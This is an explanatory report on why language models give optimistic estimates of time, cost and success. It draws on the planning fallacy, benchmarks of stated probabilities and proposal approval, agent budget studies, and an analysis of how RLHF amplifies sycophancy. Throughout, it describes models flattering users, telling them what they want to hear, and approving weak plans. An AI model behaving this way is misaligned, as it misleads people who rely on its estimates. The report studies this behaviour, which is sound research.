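# Why language models give optimistic estimates: the wish to please or missing knowledge of the world

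## What makes an estimate optimistic, and how a model comes to give one

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people ask them how long a project will take, what it will cost and whether it will succeed. Researchers have found that many of these models lean towards favourable answers. The cause is disputed. Training may have taught the models to please, or they may lack, or fail to use, knowledge of how real projects go wrong. Most of the measurements are of the probabilities models state and their judgements of proposals, so any conclusion about schedules is an inference from a different kind of estimate.

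Suppose someone in England asks an assistant for a schedule for opening a small private clinic. A favourable answer might allow a month to find premises, two months to fit them out and a month to hire staff, so that the clinic opens after four months. None of these estimates is absurd, but the schedule leaves out other time the project needs, most of it spent waiting.

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, does not let new providers carry on regulated activities until it confirms their registration, which it warns can take a few months. CQC's *Supporting documents* (2026) says that since 5 May 2026 applications must include a final building-control certificate for any location that needs building regulations approval. For these locations, the wait for registration starts only after the building work ends, so a schedule that overlaps the two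 is wrong by months. The law firm RWK Goodman adds in *What does CQC registration look like in 2026?* that CQC now returns incomplete applications, and that applicants risk losing their place in the queue. Grant Thornton's *Care homes* reports that 54% of pending applications were more than ten weeks old at the end of March 2024, up from 22% a year earlier, though these figures predate the 2026 changes.

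Staff and equipment also have lead times. Experity, an American company that supplies urgent-care clinics, advises ordering equipment three to four months before opening, allows two to three months for hiring, training and set-up, and puts the whole project at 12 to 14 months. The longest item, joining insurers' networks, takes 10 to 12 months and may not apply to an English clinic whose patients pay for their own care. The total therefore doesn't carry over, but the lead times for staff and equipment probably do. *Friction* here means everything that makes real projects slower than the work itself, such as approvals, queues, delivery times, rework and failed attempts.

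### The size and direction of an error

An *optimistic estimate* is one that errs in the favourable direction against what happens: too short, too cheap or too likely to succeed. For durations a convenient measure is the natural logarithm of estimated over actual time:

e = ln(estimated time / actual time)

If the estimate was four months and the clinic opens after twelve, e = ln(4/12), or about −1.10. An estimate of thirty-six months would give +1.10. The logarithm gives the two errors equal weight because each estimate is off by a factor of three, whereas a plain difference in months would count them as 8 and 24. It also puts a two-day task and a two-year project on one scale. A negative e is optimistic for durations and costs, but a positive e is optimistic for a chance of success, where the favourable error is a number that is too high.

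Averaging the size of errors without their signs hides whether a model is optimistic. A model that estimates half of its durations at twice their true length and the rest at half has a mean e of zero, while a model that halves them all has a mean of −0.69, but the average size of the error is 0.69 for both. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) make the same criticism of the usual measures of calibration, which compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies and add up the gaps regardless of direction. Their own benchmark keeps the sign, but it compares a model's stated chance of success with its stated chance of failure in invented scenarios that have no outcome, so the score measures a mismatch between two answers rather than error against real outcomes.

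One late project does not show that its estimate was optimistic, either. Half of comparable projects finish by the *median* time and half run past it, so a project can run late even when its estimate was the correct median. Optimistic bias shows only over many projects, when e is below zero much more often than above it.

A number can also look optimistic because it answers a different question from the one the user meant, for example by giving hours of work instead of calendar time. According to CQC's guidance page *Code snippet for new registration applications*, the main form takes two to eight hours and some of the preparation may take several weeks. The decision then takes months. "How long does registration take?" therefore has a true answer in hours and another in months, and a person with a lease to pay needs the second. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found a related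 confusion that leads to overestimates. Across 68 tasks and four model families, models asked to predict how long they themselves would need gave answers four to seven times too long, naming minutes on a human scale for tasks they completed in seconds. That is an e between +1.39 and +1.95, but it is weak evidence of how the same models would estimate times for a clinic.

The other confusion is between a median and a best case, the time if nothing goes wrong. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) explains why these can be far apart. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. With ten independent disturbances at 5% each, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Experts tend towards the best case even when they are estimating only hours of work. For *FrontierFinance*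 (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, a finance professional's estimates averaged 12.5 hours a task, but the analysts who did the tasks took more than 18. The paper attributes the gap to estimates that assumed efficient work in a familiar routine, and to grading rules that slowed the analysts down. An assistant that adds up the usual length of each step will also give a total close to the best case. If the user reads that total as a median, the estimate is optimistic even though every figure in it is defensible. A fair test of a model therefore has to specify which quantity to estimate, for instance the calendar date by which the clinic has an even chance of being open.

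### What each stage of training rewards

Developers build an assistant in stages and save copies of it, called *checkpoints*, as they go. They start with a *base model*, which they train only to predict text. For each passage in a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually followed. This training rewards similarity to written text. When a base model continues a document headed "Schedule for opening the clinic", the best continuation by this standard is the schedule such a document would contain, whether or not anyone kept to it.

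*Supervised fine-tuning* usually comes next. Developers collect example requests and answers and train the model on them in much the same way, so it is now rewarded for answers that resemble the examples. Someone who writes an example plan for a clinic usually can't find out how the plan would have turned out.

*Preference training* then moves the model toward answers that people prefer, or that a model of their judgements scores highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request, and developers fit a reward model, r, to their choices. They commonly set the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so if A scores one point higher, judges should prefer it about 73% of the time. The language model then learns to write answers with a high r, usually with a penalty for moving far from the checkpoint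 it started from. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In both methods, the reward depends on what the judge thinks when reading the answer. If judges slightly prefer a four-month schedule to a twelve-month one, training will favour the four-month schedule.

All training after the base model is called *post-training*, and many developers now include reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Nobody can check a clinic's opening date when the model proposes it, and developers don't usually score the proposed schedule against the actual opening date at any stage of training.

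*Sycophancy* is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. It can take two forms, which need different tests. A model may respond to a stated wish, as when a user writes "I hope to open by March" and gets an estimate that drifts toward March. An experimenter can detect this by changing the wish while keeping the project the same. A model may also have a general tendency to give pleasing answers, which it acquired because judges tended to like good news. This tendency appears even when the user has expressed no wish or opinion, so changing the wish will not reveal it. Cho and Koshiyama test for sycophancy by varying whether a scenario concerns "a person", "you" or "your friend". A shift between those versions would suggest that the model flatters its user in particular, but the test would miss a tendency that is equally strong in all three.

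### The planning fallacy

Psychologists have argued in similar terms about why people give optimistic estimates. In their 1977 report, Kahneman and Tversky introduced the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take despite considerable experience of earlier overruns. A forecaster can look at the particulars of the case (the *inside view*) or at how similar cases turned out (the *outside view*). Kahneman and Tversky traced the fallacy to planners' habit of taking the inside view and neglecting the outside view. The outside view relies on a *reference class*, the set of comparable past cases, and a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurred in that set or how long things took. They allowed that wishful thinking sometimes plays a part, but held that the error often persists even when underestimating carries a penalty. They cite no study for this last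 claim, which is important here because, if true, it would mean that the wish to please is not needed to produce the error.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's favourite case, about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed they needed 18 to 30 months. Then a colleague asked the team's expert how comparable teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team finished eight years later. The expert had known this base rate when he made his own guess, but he left it out and mentioned it only when asked.

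*Reference class forecasting* turns that question into a procedure. In Flyvbjerg's account, the forecaster identifies a class of similar past projects, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. The main difficulty is choosing the class. All new healthcare premises in England would provide plenty of cases, but many would be unlike the clinic. Small clinics registered since May 2026 would be more similar, but there would be few of them. The forecaster does not have to predict which delays will occur, because the durations of past projects already include their delays.

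The best-known measurement of the fallacy comes from Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when each would submit it. The average prediction was 33.9 days and the average actual time was 55.5. The ratio of the two averages is 0.61, which gives an e of −0.49. Only 29.7% of the students finished by the date they had given as their most accurate prediction. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as well as it could (27.4 days on average) and as badly as it could (48.6 days). Their ordinary prediction was much nearer to the best case than to the worst, and even the worst case was too short on average. The averages cover only 33 students because four had still not finished when the records stopped two semesters later, so the true shortfall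 was larger. The predictions were still informative, since students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77.

Two of the follow-up experiments bear on the causes in dispute. To see whether students were merely trying to look good, Buehler and colleagues told some of them that the researchers would check their predictions against the results. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest. In another experiment, students recalled how their past assignments had gone before predicting the next one. The bias disappeared only when they also had to work out how that record applied to the new task. Even then, their predictions were just as far off on average, but they missed equally in both directions.

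The parallel with models is limited, because a model that plans a user's clinic is estimating someone else's work. In the same paper, students who predicted when somebody else would finish gave times that were too long. If a model still gives optimistic estimates, either it has picked up the planner's way of writing from its training text or the optimism has a cause other than the planning fallacy.

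### Honest error and misrepresentation

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, long held that psychology could not explain their overruns. He distinguishes *optimism bias*, an error the forecaster is unaware of, from *strategic misrepresentation*, in which the forecaster deliberately distorts the figures to win approval. In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021), he quotes a consultant to whom an engineer explained the second: "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Strategic misrepresentation need not be selfish. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) lists among the causes of deception planners who misstate costs, timeframe and benefits "to please the proposing institution", which is close to sycophancy.

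Flyvbjerg's main argument was that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes, yet forecasts had not improved in decades. Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo replied in 2003 that even experts don't necessarily learn this way. After further discussion, Flyvbjerg and Kahneman agreed that honest optimism and misrepresentation both play a part, and that which one dominates depends on the pressure on the forecaster. Optimism is mostly honest when the stakes are low, but misrepresentation adds to it when the stakes are high, as when a minister is determined to have a railway built.

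The dispute about language models is much like this one, with preference training in the place of political pressure. It matters in practice for the reason Flyvbjerg gives, which is that the two causes need different remedies. Better data will not help a forecaster who is rewarded for ignoring them. But misrepresentation in his sense requires someone who knows the true figure and intends to deceive, and a model could learn to give pleasing estimates without doing either. Poor data could also explain a model's optimism if the data themselves are biased, as they would be if people wrote down their plans more often than their delays. Flyvbjerg dismissed this explanation for human forecasters because he reasoned that poor data would scatter the errors around zero, while real errors lean one way.

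There are three possible explanations for a model's optimistic estimates. Preference training may have rewarded favourable estimates because the people who judged the answers liked them. Training text may under-report delays, failures and lead times, so that the model has learned to expect projects to go more smoothly than they do. Or the model may have *inert knowledge* of friction, which it can state when asked directly but does not use when planning.

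## How optimistic model estimates have been found to be

The size and direction of the error depend on what the model is estimating, and any explanation has to account for both. Most tested models give probabilities of success and failure that add up to more than 100%, which one benchmark counts as optimism, and most approve research proposals that experts consider weak. When models carry out tasks themselves, they tend to underestimate the resources they still need, but the newest ones usually overestimate how many minutes they will take. There is very little evidence about how models estimate the calendar time of projects that people carry out, which is the estimate that matters most for the clinic.

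### Chances of success and failure

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios, ten in each of six areas: study, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and projects at work. In one of them, a neighbourhood clothing shop is deciding whether to sell online. The owner has basic computer skills but has never run an online shop, and a few regular customers have asked about ordering online. Cho and Koshiyama left out base rates so that the model would have to use judgement rather than arithmetic, and left out dates and company names because they would become outdated. They also excluded cases with a near-certain answer, so reasonable estimates should lie between 20% and 80%.

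Each model estimates two probabilities for a scenario, in separate requests. For the shop, these are the probability that the online channel becomes profitable and the probability that it does not. The model gives a whole number from 0 to 100 with a sentence or two of reasons, and is instructed to use only the information in the scenario. Cho and Koshiyama repeated every question five to ten times. They left out answers of exactly 50, which they treated as refusals. Including them would have changed each model's score by at most 1.3 points.

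Since the channel either becomes profitable or doesn't, the two answers should add up to 100. *Skew* measures how far they depart from that, in percentage points:

Skew = stated chance of success − (100 − stated chance of failure)

The abstract of the paper gives the example of a model that assigns a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The Skew is 70 − (100 − 15) = −15, which is pessimistic by the formula. A reader of a paper about optimism will probably take the example as optimistic, since 15% looks like a low risk of failure for a startup, and the abstract describes the missing 15 points only as a distortion. In an appendix, Cho and Koshiyama call a similar response pessimistic, in which GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing it, for a Skew of −8.

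Both readings of the startup example are possible. If the 70% chance of success is correct, the chance of failure should be 30%, and the model has understated the risk. If the 15% chance of failure is correct, the chance of success should be 85%, and the model has understated the startup's prospects. The score is the same in both cases because the formula simplifies to success plus failure minus 100. A model that gives 65% for success and 50% for failure scores +15, but so does one that gives 50% for success and 65% for failure, which few people would call optimistic.

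Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive Skew, from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative scores. These differences are not noise, since the 95% intervals extend only about two or three points either side, and a model's score changes little when the scenarios are in another language. Cho and Koshiyama break down the scores of six models by area. Five of the six had positive scores in the ten project scenarios, such as delivering a report to a client or launching a product, and GPT-5.4 scored +13.7.

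For the same six models, Cho and Koshiyama also give the average answer to each question, from a smaller run of the test. The last column of the table below, added for this report, is the average of the stated chance of success and 100 minus the stated chance of failure. It rises when a model gives a higher chance of success or a lower chance of failure.

| Model | Chance of success | Chance of failure | Skew | Combined chance of success |
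|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 count as optimistic even though they gave failure a clearly higher chance than success. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counts as pessimistic, although its combined figure is level with Haiku's and slightly above Gemini's. Cho and Koshiyama recognise the problem for one model, GPT-5.4-mini, whose score they attribute to "joint inflation" of both answers rather than to optimism about the outcome. But the same objection applies to their main result, because a positive Skew shows that a model tends to give a high probability to whichever outcome the question names.

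That tendency could still mislead a user. Someone planning a clinic is more likely to ask for the chance that it opens on time than for the chance that it doesn't. In the table, GPT-5.4 gives an average chance of success of 54.2% when asked about success, but its answers imply only 44.5% when it is asked about failure. The usual way of asking therefore makes the estimate about ten points more favourable.

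Skew also misses any error that is the same in both answers. A model that puts success at 95% and failure at 5% scores zero, even if most such projects fail. A consistent but overconfident forecast like this should worry a user who is about to sign a lease. Since the scenarios have no outcomes, the 16 scores cannot show whether the models' estimates of success are too high.

The sign of the score also depends on the kind of question. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model how strongly it would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. Six of the seven models now had a negative Skew, between −13 and −69. They read this as caution, but the formula has the same weakness here. Llama 3.3, at about −70, gave two ratings that added up to only about 30, so it recommended neither course strongly. When the researchers asked the models to rate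 the importance of opportunities and of risks, all seven scored between +16 and +42.

### Judgements of research proposals

Testing whether models are too favourable requires an independent standard. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses peer review as that standard to test whether a model can recognise a badly designed study before anyone spends money on running it. Ho and colleagues started from 35,209 papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference whose reviewers score a paper's soundness separately from its other merits. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and nearly agreed, labelled those with an average soundness score of 3 or more as strong and those with 2 or less as weak, and dropped the ones in between.

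They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn each paper into the proposal it might have started as, keeping the hypothesis and planned experiments in nearly the original words and removing the results. A second check compared the claims in each proposal with the source paper and rejected the proposal if the paper supported fewer than 70% of them. This left 1,099 proposals, 458 weak and 641 strong.

Twelve models read the proposals and classified each as high or low in soundness, giving their reasons first. On average they approved 91.8% of the strong proposals, but also 74.0% of the weak ones. Overall, they approved about 84% of the proposals, though only 58% were labeled strong. The models differed widely. Llama 3.3 approved 98.0% of the weak proposals, while GPT-5.4 approved 35.4%.

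One objection is that the ICLR reviewers had seen the results and may have marked papers down for disappointing experiments that no reader of the proposal could have foreseen. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. The models approved 64.8% of the proposals these experts considered unsound. Scoring the same 327 proposals by the reviewers' labels gives 65.3%, so the choice of label makes almost no difference. Both figures are lower than the earlier 74.0% because of which proposals the experts happened to judge. Since only one expert judged each proposal, the study can't show how often two experts would have agreed, or how many weak proposals a typical researcher would have let through.

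Models might also have recognised published papers from their training text. To check this, Ho and colleagues tested models with training cut-offs before 2026 on submissions from that year alone, and the approval rate for weak proposals was much the same, at 77.5%. A system that looks up related research before judging still approved 65.7% of weak proposals in one comparison, even with a demanding pass mark.

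It is harder to say whether the approvals reflect optimism or just a low standard. The word "sound" does not specify how good a plan has to be, and a stricter prompt replaces many of the false approvals with false rejections. But a low standard can't be the whole explanation, because the models often fail to tell weak proposals from strong ones, approving the weak ones only 18 percentage points less often. GPT-5.4, at least, does notice gross faults. After Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 strong proposals, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The flaws the models miss are presumably subtler. A clinic schedule that leaves out the wait for registration may have a similar flaw, since every line in it can be correct, but this is only an analogy, as the study did not test schedules.

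Across the seven models that took both tests, the correlation between Skew and approval of weak proposals is about −0.05. Claude Opus 4.6 approved 71.8% of the weak proposals despite a pessimistic Skew. GPT-5.4 approved the fewest, although its Skew is +10.0. Llama 3.3 is high on both measures. With so few models, only a strong relationship would show up, but these results don't support treating optimism as a single trait that models have to different degrees.

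### The budget an agent still needs

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. Researchers can record exactly the resources an agent uses, so they can compare estimates with actual use.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) first let an agent carry out a task without telling it to keep to a budget. They then replayed the record to the same model, stopping after each step to ask how much more it would need to finish. The model had to give a lower and an upper bound or declare the task impossible. The budget was in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, in three of the four test environments: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that need several searches, and repairs to real software. The fourth was a simulated warehouse, in which the agent managed stock over 24 weeks and estimated money,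 weeks and storage space.

Lin and colleagues tested five models in four environments. In all 20 combinations, the model's range was more often too low than too high, from the early steps of a task to the late ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B were the most optimistic, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were the closest to balanced. Models that were weaker at a task were also more optimistic about it. The comparison counts misses in each direction, so it shows which way the estimates lean but not the average size of the error.

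Models also kept predicting success on runs that eventually failed. After using 60% of the budget, they still did so more than 70% of the time, and that share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. This probably explains some of the underestimates too. An agent that is going to fail often keeps working until it reaches the limit, so a model that predicts it will finish soon underestimates what remains.

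Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on recorded outcomes from the box-pushing puzzle. Supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy at predicting success or failure from 25.5% to about 90%. Its ranges improved less, containing the true remaining budget 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When the researchers moved trained models to a different task, the models kept only 17 to 36% of their original score. If training had removed a general bias towards optimism, more of the gain would probably have carried over. The result fits better with the models having learned how much budget one kind of task uses, though the transfer tests covered only small models and two tasks.

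### The time a model expects to take

When asked to estimate time in minutes, models usually overestimate rather than underestimate. Garikaparthi's headline result is that models overestimate their own running time four to seven times, but this describes only the two OpenAI models in the study. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The two small models with public weights guessed too low, with median ratios of 0.55 for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 for Qwen3-8B. Their estimates did not correlate significantly with the times the tasks took. OLMo3-7B guessed somewhat too high on easy tasks and only 0.39 of the actual time on very hard ones, which is the pattern expected if it gave similar answers whatever the task.

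Garikaparthi's explanation is that models have learned from text how long such tasks take people but have no information about their own speed. Even GPT-5 seems to have relied on how hard a task sounded. It correctly picked the slower task in only two of 11 pairs chosen so that the harder-sounding task finished sooner.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) studied the same question with newer models and longer tasks. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, programming, office software and research. Each agent first estimated how many minutes it would need for a task, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit, timed from outside its workspace. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were too long for 83% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra's for 66% and Fable 5.1's for 63%.

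On average, Sol's forecasts were about three times the actual duration, Astra's 1.4 times and Fable's 1.3 times. As logarithms, these ratios give an e of about +1.10, +0.34 and +0.26, where a positive number means the forecast was too long. For Astra and Fable, the average overestimate is small compared with the scatter, since a typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.9 for Astra and 2.6 for Fable, in either direction. All three models are newer than any in the tests of Skew, research proposals and agent budgets, so those results may no longer describe current models.

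These overestimates are weak evidence of a pessimistic disposition, because much the same forecast can be accurate for one model and far too long for another that stops sooner. In an earlier experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild existing programs, and both models tended to forecast about an hour and a half whatever the program. Opus worked for 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts were nearly right. GPT-5.5 stopped after 17.5 minutes on average, which made its forecasts about four times too long.

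Newer models evidently do not just quote human durations when estimating their own time, though these estimates are still too long. In another preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models how long tasks would take them and how long they would take a skilled professional. Fable 5's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. The gap was wider for larger tasks. For one large program, Fable 5 forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not compare the human estimates with records of people doing the work, so those estimates could be too short or too long.

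Agents can underestimate the tokens they need and still overestimate the minutes, because running time is the amount of work multiplied by the time each unit of work takes, so the logarithmic errors add. Suppose an agent predicts half as many steps as it will need, an error of −0.69, and four times the actual time per step, an error of +1.39. Its forecast in minutes is then twice the true time, with an e of +0.69, even though its estimate of the work was optimistic. Neither *BAGEN* nor *AgentTime* separates these two errors on the same runs, and the studies also differ in their models, their tasks and the point at which the agent gives its estimate. The error about the amount of work, or about the number of separate waits, would carry over to an estimate for a clinic, but the error about the agent's own speed would not, because that speed has no bearing on how long a builder takes.

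### How long people take

Few studies seem to have compared models' estimates of human work with recorded durations, and the closest ones are mostly about software. *BRIDGE* (2026), a study of how hard tasks are for people and for models, had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimate from task descriptions how many minutes a human expert would need. The prompts included reference points across the expected range of difficulty. This is a sensible way to get good estimates, but it makes the test less useful for measuring bias, because a model whose estimates would be far too short without reference points may give accurate ones with them.

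In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, used a model to estimate how long pieces of programming work would have taken without AI. The model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of human estimates, and the correlation between the logarithms of the two was 0.83. But there were only 34 cases, and the human figures were themselves estimates, 26 of them made by staff looking back at their own sessions with a coding agent. If the staff underestimated the time as Buehler's students did, a model that shared their error would look accurate.

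In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), the AI company Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would take with and without AI. The estimates without AI averaged about 90 minutes. Overestimating this time would inflate the calculated productivity gain, which would suit a company that sells AI. Anthropic tested Claude's estimates on software tasks from Jira, a program teams use to record and track their work. According to METR, the correlation in logarithms was 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.67 for human estimators.

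A correlation of that size means that the estimates account for a little over a fifth of the variation in the logarithms of the times. It isn't evidence of bias, since a model that halved every duration exactly would have a correlation of 1 and an e of −0.69. Claude's estimates were reportedly too long for short tasks and too short for long ones, which is more informative than the correlation. If the same pattern holds for whole projects, a clinic's schedule would come out too short. The pattern could arise without any wish to please, since a forecaster who is unsure how long things take and stays near a typical figure will make the same errors.

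Opening a clinic is also very different from completing a software task. A Jira task is usually work for one person or a small team, whereas most of the delay in opening a clinic is waiting between pieces of work. A model could estimate every task correctly and still give an opening date that is months too early. Construction projects and clinical trials would be a better test because they involve the same kinds of waiting and often have records of both planned and actual dates.

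## The case that preference training produces optimism

A rater working for an AI developer might compare two plans for opening a clinic. The comparison usually takes minutes, and nobody waits a year to find out whether the clinic opened. A confident four-month schedule can therefore be rated above a twelve-month one, with no penalty if it proves wrong. On this argument, preference training can produce optimism even if the raters are conscientious and the model knows a good deal about clinics. Raters only have to favor shorter schedules on average, because training can then amplify that preference.

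### From a rater's choice to a shorter estimate

The reward model reproduces any bias the raters have. If they pick the short schedule in 73 of 100 comparisons, that schedule scores about one point higher, since ln(73/27) ≈ 1. The calculation doesn't use the time the project actually took.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when developers train a model against such scores. For a given request, training looks for the distribution π over answers y that maximises

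average of r(y) under π − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

The second term penalizes the trained model for moving away from the starting model, π_base. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_base(y)) over the trained model's answers, so it is zero if training changes nothing and grows as the two models become more different. A larger β weakens the penalty, so the model is trained harder. Many other papers use β for the weight of the penalty, so in those papers a larger β strengthens it. Despite the subscript "base", the starting model has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning.

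The solution takes only a few lines. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same number c for every answer:

r(y) − (1/β) × [ln(π(y)/π_base(y)) + 1] = c

Solving for π(y), and writing Z for the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1, gives

π(y) = π_base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Training thus multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of β times its reward, and then rescales.

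A hypothetical model answers "6 months" with probability 0.3 and "12 months" with probability 0.7, so its mean estimate is 10.2 months. If the short answer has a reward advantage of 1 and β is 1, the short answer's weight becomes 0.3 × exp(1), or 0.82, while the long answer's stays at 0.7. After rescaling, the short answer has a probability of 0.82/1.52, or about 0.54, and the mean estimate falls to about 8.8 months. If the clinic actually takes 12 months, the average error e goes from −0.21 to −0.37.

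A much weaker preference can have the same effect if training optimizes the reward more strongly. Raters who choose the short schedule only 55% of the time, a preference that would be hard to notice in any single comparison, give it a reward advantage of 0.2. That advantage lowers the mean estimate only to 9.9 months at β = 1, but at β = 5 it again lowers it to 8.8 months.

Shapira and colleagues derive a general condition for this kind of drift. For any measurable feature of an answer, they show that training changes its average by the covariance, under the starting model, between the feature and exp(β × r), divided by Z. Sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief, therefore rises if and only if this quantity is positive on average over requests that convey such a belief. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the change is

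p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting probability of the feature, m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) among answers that have it, and m₀ is the same average among the rest. In the example this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (e − 1)/1.52, or 0.24, which is the rise from 0.30 to 0.54. When β is small, the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. Because the theorem holds for any feature, "gives an estimate under eight months" will do as well as "agrees with the user". It can therefore describe a general lean toward pleasing answers as well.

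The factor p × (1 − p) limits the argument. A starting model that gave six months only a 2% chance would end at about 5%, and its mean estimate would fall from 11.9 to 11.7 months. Preference training of this kind amplifies answers that the model already gives some of the time. The explanation therefore requires a model that is unsure how long clinics take. That is plausible, but it means the explanation partly overlaps with the one based on missing knowledge.

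Averages can also mislead when training pushes strongly toward high scores. Suppose nine in ten short schedules look slapdash and score −1, the tenth is detailed and persuasive and scores 3, and every long schedule scores 0. Short schedules then average −0.6, which is worse than long ones, and training at β = 0.1 makes them rarer. At β = 1, training makes them more common because the persuasive tenth dominates the exponential average. These numbers are only an illustration, but Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen.

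The same mathematics can also favour pessimistic estimates, because a few short schedules that nearly all raters reject can outweigh a mild preference for the short schedule in most pairs. If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, short schedules have the higher average reward only when the log-odds of choosing them, averaged over pairs of one short and one long schedule, are positive. Suppose 55% of raters choose the short schedule in each of nine pairs, but only 2% do in a tenth, where the short schedule is absurd. The average log-odds are then −0.21, so the long schedules have the higher average reward.

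### What raters and reward models favour

To test how often real reward models meet the condition, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the derivation predicts, having more answers to choose from increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others, so selection favoured correct answers on most questions. Trivia may be a favourable case, though, because a reward model can learn the right answers, whereas nobody can know a clinic's opening date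 in advance.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of the raters. It used 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public collection of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, and a regression used those comparisons to predict which answer the crowdworker chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers were also favored.

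One of the 23 features was "optimistic", and it ranks near the bottom of the list, while "authoritative" ranks near the top. This counts against the idea that raters simply like cheerfulness. It is weaker evidence against the argument about schedules, because a four-month schedule can be sober in tone. If anything, the ranking suggests that raters would prefer a short schedule because it sounded as if its writer had opened clinics before.

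Sharma and colleagues also tested how often a convincing falsehood beats a correction. They wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and scored the replies with the preference model behind Claude 2, an assistant from 2023. The model scored an elaborate reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also generally preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A rater who has never dealt with the Care Quality Commission is in much the same position when comparing a month-by-month plan with "probably about a year".

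Raters' preference for agreeable answers looks smaller in newer work. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far each answer in three preference datasets went along with the user. In hh-rlhf, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie, with both answers graded equally agreeable.

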